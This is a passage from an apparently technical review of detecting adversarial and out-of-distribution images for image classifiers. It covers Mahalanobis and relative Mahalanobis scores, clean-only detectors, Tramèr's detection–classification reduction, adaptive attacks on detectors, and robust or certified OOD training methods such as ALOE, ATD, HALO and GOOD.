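The numbers in this example are invented, and Lorenz and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved. But the example accounts for both the 0.12% and the 99.95% on PGD. It also counts against the conjecture, suggested by Long and colleagues' results, that many PGD steps bring an image unusually close to the average of the wrong class. That conjecture predicts a low distance in the features just before the last layer, which OpenOOD's version of the score uses, but on these networks PGD seems to overshoot the average.

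DeepFool, by contrast, leaves the network with low confidence in its prediction. On CIFAR-10, the highest class probability detected DeepFool with an AUROC of 86.85%, the best of the 16 detectors on that attack and close to the 88.0% that the same score reaches on near-OOD images. An OOD detector can therefore detect a low-confidence attack about as well as it detects near-OOD images, yet fail completely when an attack produces high confidence.

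The Mahalanobis score's 52.93% on FGSM is far below the more than 99% that Lee and colleagues reported. They combined several layers, with weights fitted on FGSM, whereas OpenOOD's basic version uses one layer and no attack data. Most of the original detector's success on FGSM therefore seems to come from combining layers and fitting the weights rather than from the distance in the last layer alone, although the datasets and networks also differ.

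Lorenz and colleagues also compared heat maps of the image regions that influenced each classification. Attacks generally changed the map, but DeepFool left many maps nearly the same. The researchers propose adding a change in the heat map to the definition of an adversarial image. This criterion helps describe attacks, but a detector can't use it directly because an operator has no clean original to compare with.

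### The Mahalanobis score on near-OOD images

Lorenz and colleagues see a basic conflict in which detectors do well on either attacks or natural changes, but rarely on both. The original Mahalanobis score fits that description. It was the best of the 16 on PGD, but it does poorly on new classes that resemble the training classes. In Zhang and colleagues' 2023 results for OpenOOD v1.5, its AUROC on near-OOD images was below that of the highest class probability on all three of these training sets:

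| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | about 88 | about 80 | about 76 |
| Mahalanobis | about 84 | about 59 | about 55 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | about 90 | about 80 | about 77 |

These figures differ greatly from the detection rates above 90% that Lee and colleagues reported in 2018. OpenOOD runs the basic version of the detector, whereas Lee and colleagues tuned a multi-layer version on examples of each OOD set. They also left out the hardest pairing of their datasets, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They did test Tiny ImageNet images, which OpenOOD classes as near-OOD, and the detector caught at least 95% of them on CIFAR-10 when tuned on OOD images. The tuning and traces left by shrinking the images may each explain some of that success.

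The relative score corrects a specific weakness. It subtracts a second distance, measured from a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the clean training images regardless of class. With $d_c(x)$ for the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ and $d_0(x)$ for the distance to the whole training set, it is

$$R(x) = \min_c d_c(x) - d_0(x),$$

and a high value counts as abnormal. Suppose a dim photograph of a dog is 100 from the nearest class and 95 from the training set as a whole, while a photograph of an unknown animal is 60 and 40 away. The original score rates the dog as more abnormal. The relative score gives it 5 and the unknown animal 20, because the dog is unusual in a way that has little to do with its class.

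The subtraction could also remove an attack's signal, since an attack may move an image away from all the training data. Something like this may have happened with masked PGD on ImageNet, where AUROC was 89.98% for the original score and 50.99% for the relative one. But on CIFAR-100, the relative score had an AUROC of 74.7% to 81.0% on all four attacks, close to its 80% on near-OOD images. It used one direction throughout and no attack examples.

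The relative score is therefore the clearest case among these 16 of one untuned score that works on both tasks, though not very well on either. If the scores of clean and abnormal images were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 80% would catch only about a third of abnormal images at a 5% false alarm rate.

### Detectors fitted only to clean images

With a detector that learns nothing from abnormal examples, researchers don't have to choose which ones to tune it on. The detector uses the same parameters for attacks and OOD images, so testing it on both shows directly whether those parameters work for both.

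Raghuram and colleagues (2021) built such a detector in *A General Framework for Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*. At each layer, it finds an image's nearest neighbours among clean training images and checks whether their classes fit the class that the network predicts. It turns the result into a p-value, the probability that a clean image would give a result at least as unusual. Then it combines the p-values from all layers. One way to do this is Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

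$$F = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ln p_\ell.$$

If each of four layers gives a p-value of 0.1, none is remarkable alone, but $F$ is 18.4 and the combined p-value is about 0.018. Combining the p-values lets a detector use many layer scores without raising too many false alarms or missing weak signals. The calculation assumes that the layers are independent, but neighbouring layers are not, so the threshold should be set from clean images rather than from the formula.

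Raghuram and colleagues tested the approach on both attacks and OOD images and reported that it compared well with five other detectors. Their study supports using one score for both kinds of abnormal input, fitted without examples of either. It doesn't test whether training on one task helps with the other, because the detector trains on neither.

Manufacturers have many pictures of good products and few of any particular defect, so the anomaly detectors they use for inspection often learn from good products alone. *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, adapted one of these detectors, "uninformed students", to detect adversarial attacks.

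The system has a pretrained teacher network and several student networks. The students learn to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images only, so their features should differ more from the teacher's on abnormal images. The size of the difference is the anomaly score. Rojas used a ResNet-18 as the teacher and gave the students a different architecture. If the architectures were similar, an attack that changed the teacher's features might change the students' features in the same way, and the difference would stay small.

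Rojas contrasts this with an earlier student-teacher detector by Park and Kang that uses attack examples. During training, the teacher receives a clean image while the student receives its FGSM version and learns to match the teacher's features for the clean one. When both later receive an attacked image, the teacher's features change, while the student's should stay close to those for the clean image. The student therefore learns to produce features that differ greatly from the teacher's on FGSM images, but the detector again depends on the attack used in training.

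On four image datasets, Rojas compared the clean-only version with LID, the Mahalanobis detector and a detector taken from an image-generating network. The clean-only version did better than the others on two datasets and about as well on the other two when the perturbations were large. Rojas expects small perturbations to produce low anomaly scores, and suggests using other defences against them, such as training the classifier on attacked images. This limitation matters because many of the attacks in the transfer experiments make small changes.

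The thesis shows that a method built to find scratches and dents can also find attacks, after a change of teacher and new training on each dataset. This is evidence that the method works for both kinds of input, but not that a single fitted detector does, because the evaluation concerns attacks. The students are trained without attacks, so the same fitted detector could also score CIFAR-100 images or house numbers. That test would show whether its large differences are specific to attacks or appear on any unfamiliar input.

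## Theory and tests with attackers who target the detector

In nearly all the tests so far, the attacker knew nothing about the detector, so any image that evaded it did so by luck. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for such images deliberately.

Let $\mathrm{miss}(x')$ be 1 if the image $x'$ fools the classifier and the detector accepts it, and 0 otherwise. An unseen attack turns each clean image $x$ into one altered image $A(x)$, whereas a detector-aware attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget. Averaged over clean images, the miss rates are

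$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{miss}(A(x))\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathrm{miss}(x+\delta)\Big].$$

The miss rate with the maximum is never lower than with $A$, provided that $A$ stays within the budget, and it can be far higher. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the images from each of 20 unseen attacks, and its misses are independent across attacks. It would do very well in a transfer test, but for $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$ of clean images, at least one of the 20 attacks would evade it, and an attacker who knows the detector could choose that attack.

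Nobody can exactly compute the maximum over every possible perturbation for a large network, so researchers estimate it by running a particular detector-aware attack. If the attack succeeds, the detector has a weakness, but even if it fails, a better attack might succeed.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to judge claims about detection without running any attack. It treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects it. A system that rejects everything is not robust, because it never labels the clean image.

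One can turn such a system into a classifier that always gives a label. Suppose an attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. If the system accepts $\hat x$, the new classifier returns the system's label. If the system rejects $\hat x$, the new classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that image.

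The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is in range and the system accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$, but the label is still right, since

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images. Within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the system gives the right label to every image that it accepts. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ on every image for which the original system was robust at distance $\epsilon$.

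Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because turning one valid message into the other takes three flips. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The search makes the new classifier too slow to use. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\epsilon/2 = 4/255$, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels, so there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to check.

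Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier robust at distance $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector robust at distance $\epsilon$ by rejecting an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacker moves an image by up to $\epsilon$, the midpoint between the original and the altered image is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so a wrong label on the altered image triggers a rejection. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean images can fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

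### What strong detection results would imply

Many detection papers report results that, if they held against every attack, would imply classifiers far better than any known. To make the comparison, Tramèr adds up the ways in which the system can fail:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1-(\text{false alarm rate}+\text{miss rate}+\text{classifier error}).$$

The detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for instance, had a false alarm rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10, and its classifier was wrong on 5% of clean images. Together, these rates give a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a straight-line distance of 4. This result would imply that a classifier exists with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

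The table shows this comparison for detectors that earlier sections discussed.

| Detector | Images | Budget $\epsilon$ | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 per value | at least 98% | 94% |
| LID (Ma and colleagues) | MNIST | distance of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | distance of 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
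| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | distance of 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | distance of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Tramèr examined 14 detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then available, a breakthrough that none of the papers claimed.

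Most of the 12 papers tested fixed attacks, and Tramèr reads their results as estimates of the worst case, which is a stronger claim than some of the papers made. The reported numbers may still be correct, because a detector can catch 99% of CW images and fail against an attacker who targets it. Tramèr chose detectors partly for how easily their results could be converted, so the count isn't a failure rate for the field.

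The same conversion works for detectors published later. When Karkar and colleagues trained and tested the transport detector on APGD images of CIFAR-10, it had a false alarm rate of 6.3% and missed 0.7% of successful attacks, while the classifier was wrong on 7.5% of clean images. If APGD were the worst possible attack, these rates would imply a robust accuracy of at least 85.5% at a budget of 0.03, and that a classifier exists that is equally robust at 0.015. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only about 79% at almost the same budget, 4/255. The detector would therefore probably do much worse against the strongest possible attack than it did against APGD.

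Tramèr argues that the implied classifier would be surprising even though it is very slow. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so robust classification is clearly possible, but the reduction gives an actual recipe for it that uses no more training data than the detector did. Existing evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on attacked images classify every attacked training image correctly, but not new ones. Tramèr acknowledges that whether a very slow search could make up for missing data is an open question.

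Certified detectors and classifiers, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, fit the factor of two closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at half that budget, 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results are only modest support, because unlimited computation could improve certification by checking every image within the budget.

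The reduction doesn't cover patch attacks. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the inequality the proof depends on.

### What developers found when they attacked their own detectors

In 2018, Ma and colleagues tested LID against a version of the CW attack designed to evade it, using 1,000 clean images from each of three datasets. When the detector used LID from every layer, the attack failed on every image. When it used only one layer, the attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the house-number images. They concluded that adapting the attack to LID did not make detection harder. As Tramèr notes, stronger attacks later completely broke many of the detectors from this period, so near-perfect results against a developer's own attack deserve little weight.

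Karkar and colleagues reported less perfect and more believable figures. They started with 1,700 adversarial images that fooled the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 but that the transport detector had caught. The attacker knew everything about the network but could see only whether the detector flagged an image. The table gives the share of these images that the attacker managed to get past the detector while still fooling the network.

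| Detector | Standard network | Network with transport penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.7% | 12.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector also starts from a lower detection rate. In the main experiments on the standard network, it caught 83.5% of successful CW images after training on CW, while the transport detector caught 98.6%. If those rates apply here, the Mahalanobis detector would still catch about 62% of the attacks and the transport detector about 82%.

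An attacker who knew which features the transport detector uses did better against the penalised network, where 14% of the images that had been detected then escaped detection. Karkar and colleagues conclude that detection falls to 85% at worst. The 14% figure is consistent with that, but on the standard network even the less informed attacker reduced detection to slightly below 85%.

They write that the attacks do not circumvent the detector, "at least not easily", and that the better-informed attack could probably be improved. Much of the attacker's difficulty comes from the random forest, which provides no gradient, rather than from the transport features. However, they attacked a simpler version of the detector, without a separate forest for each predicted class, and they expect the full version to resist better.

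The transport penalty more than halved the attacker's success against the transport detector, but it also made the detector much worse at detecting CW attacks when trained on FGM. A change can therefore help against an attacker who targets the detector but hurt detection of unseen attacks, so neither test can replace the other.

### Training OOD detectors to withstand attacks

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) showed in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks* that attackers can also mislead OOD detectors with tiny changes to images. One of the best detectors of the time accepted only 4.2% of OOD images when its threshold accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. When they attacked both kinds of image, changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step out of 255, it accepted 99.0% of the OOD images.

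That detector relied on outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on a large extra collection of images and pushes it to give every class equal probability on them. Their own method, ALOE, does the same with attacked images. At each training step it looks for the worst perturbation of each clean image and each outlier, then adjusts the network to handle them:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{\text{clean}}\max_{\delta}\,\big[-\log F_y(x+\delta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\text{outliers}}\max_{\delta}\,L\big(F(x+\delta),\,\mathcal U\big).$$

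$F$ gives the class probabilities, $F_y$ is the probability of the true class, $\mathcal U$ is the uniform distribution over classes, $L$ measures how far the network's output is from $\mathcal U$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers.

The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the clean images, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training or detector | No attack | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 |
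|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 88.5 | 32.5 | 1.1 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5 | 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Attacked clean images only | 87.2 | 66.7 | 48.0 |
| Attacked clean images, unaltered outliers | 97.8 | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| ALOE | 98.3 | 91.3 | 75.5 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 98.6 | 92.7 | 78.8 |

Attacking both groups in training clearly helps. ALOE with ODIN had the headline result of 92.7%, but the attack ignored ODIN's pre-processing step, so the 91.3% for ALOE alone comes from a fairer test. Both methods still make too many errors for an operator to be comfortable. Even ALOE with ODIN accepted 41.6% of the attacked OOD images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC under the smallest attack was only 66.6%.

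Chen and colleagues also checked whether robust OOD detectors catch ordinary adversarial images. They argue that the detectors shouldn't, because the true class hasn't changed. At a 5% false alarm rate, ALOE flagged 8.9% of PGD images of CIFAR-10, so it is nearly useless as an adversarial detector. Chen and colleagues take the low rates across all their detectors as a sign that adversarial images are closer to in-distribution images than to OOD ones. But on CIFAR-100, a detector using the highest class probability flagged just 0.06% of PGD images, compared with 5% of clean images. By this score, PGD images do differ from clean ones, because they appear too normal, as they did with most of the detectors that Lorenz and colleagues tested.

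Two years later, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues re-tested earlier defences on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, 2022). Almost all of them did worse than random guessing. Some had looked robust because their developers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, and others because they had been tested with a small budget. This doesn't contradict ALOE's results, which only cover budgets up to 4/255.

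Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD, an adversarially trained discriminator that learns to separate in-distribution features from OOD ones. The features come from a separate classifier already trained to resist attacks. Real outliers cover only some of the ways an image can be abnormal, so a generator also produces artificial OOD features, which it adjusts to fool the discriminator. During training, the researchers attack the in-distribution images and the real outliers but not the generated features, which are already difficult examples.

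ATD beat all the earlier methods by a large margin under attack and kept a high AUROC on unaltered images. In a two-dimensional example in the paper, training on attacked clean points pushed the detector's boundary away from the clean points, while training on attacked OOD points pulled it closer to them. Where clean and OOD images lie near each other, gaining robustness for one group therefore means losing some for the other.

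Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, address this trade-off with separate training terms for accuracy on unaltered images and for stability under attack, which an operator can weight as needed. A further "helper" term counteracts the tendency of training on attacked images to leave wider margins than the budget requires. On the OpenOOD datasets, they report these average AUROC gains over the next best method:

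| Images under attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 3.15 |
| Clean images only | 8.99 |
| OOD images only | 6.79 |
| Both | 5.44 |

The gains are substantial for a field where small improvements are common, but they show improvement over other methods, not how many attacks still succeed. Lyons Keenan and colleagues motivate the work with a hypothetical self-driving car that fails to slow down in fog because someone has tampered with its camera feed. Their results, like those for ALOE and ATD, come from research image datasets, not deployed systems.

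### Guarantees and what they leave out

A guarantee also holds against better attacks, provided they stay within the same budget. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained classifiers called GOOD, whose confidence provably stays low around OOD images. They used interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each number in the network as the pixels vary within the budget.

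Suppose a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the next unit subtracts $a$ from this output, the method gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. The true range is only −0.2 to 0.2, because the result is $a-b$. The method gives a wider range because it treats $a$ as if it could vary independently in the two units. The bounds are always valid but can be too wide to be useful, so the training is also designed to narrow them.

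At the last layer, the bounds limit how far any logit can exceed another. If no logit in a ten-class network can exceed another by more than 1, the highest class probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+9e^{-1}}\approx 23\%.$$

For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 is guaranteed to assign less than 22.7% confidence to every class, even if an attacker changes each pixel value by up to 0.01.

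The guarantee covers attempts to make an OOD image look normal, but only for images that someone has checked and changes within a fixed budget. It doesn't cover altered clean images, whether the attacker wants them misclassified or rejected. Because the guarantee is this narrow, the network doesn't have to give up much accuracy on clean images. The network in the chimpanzee example classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas an earlier network with guarantees for clean images, at a slightly smaller budget, classified 71.2% correctly.

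Bitterwolf and colleagues also compute a guaranteed AUROC, which compares unaltered clean images with the worst case for each OOD image. With house numbers as the clean images and a budget of 0.03, it was at least 97% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of classrooms. The results were much weaker with CIFAR-10 as the clean images and CIFAR-100 as the OOD images, even at a budget of 0.01:

| Training | No attack | Strongest attack tried | Guaranteed |
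|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, bounds on 80% of outliers | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, bounds on all outliers | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

ACET, an earlier method that trains on attacked outliers, did best against the attacks tested, but a stronger attack might still defeat it. GOOD's guaranteed performance is close to chance. The paper describes the version of GOOD with bounds on 80% of the outliers as the better compromise, because the outlier collection includes some images of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowers confidence on clean images.

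Work from 2026 extends guarantees to other settings, but the guarantees still cover only one kind of error. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that provably refuses every adversarial image within a set straight-line distance of its clean original. In principle, a detector can do this by accepting an image only after proving that all images within that distance have the same label. An adversarial image always fails this check because its clean original is within that distance and has a different label. Some clean images fail too. A detector that refused every image would also satisfy the guarantee, so a detector's usefulness depends on its false alarm rate.

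*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies detectors that keep updating themselves with the inputs they receive, which lets an attacker corrupt their estimate of what is normal. Its detector, WARDEN, has a guaranteed limit on false alarms, and its average false alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.8% at every attack strength, within that guarantee. But the share of OOD inputs it caught fell from 61.5% without an attack to 0.4% under strong attacks, when it flagged clean inputs about eleven times as often as OOD inputs.
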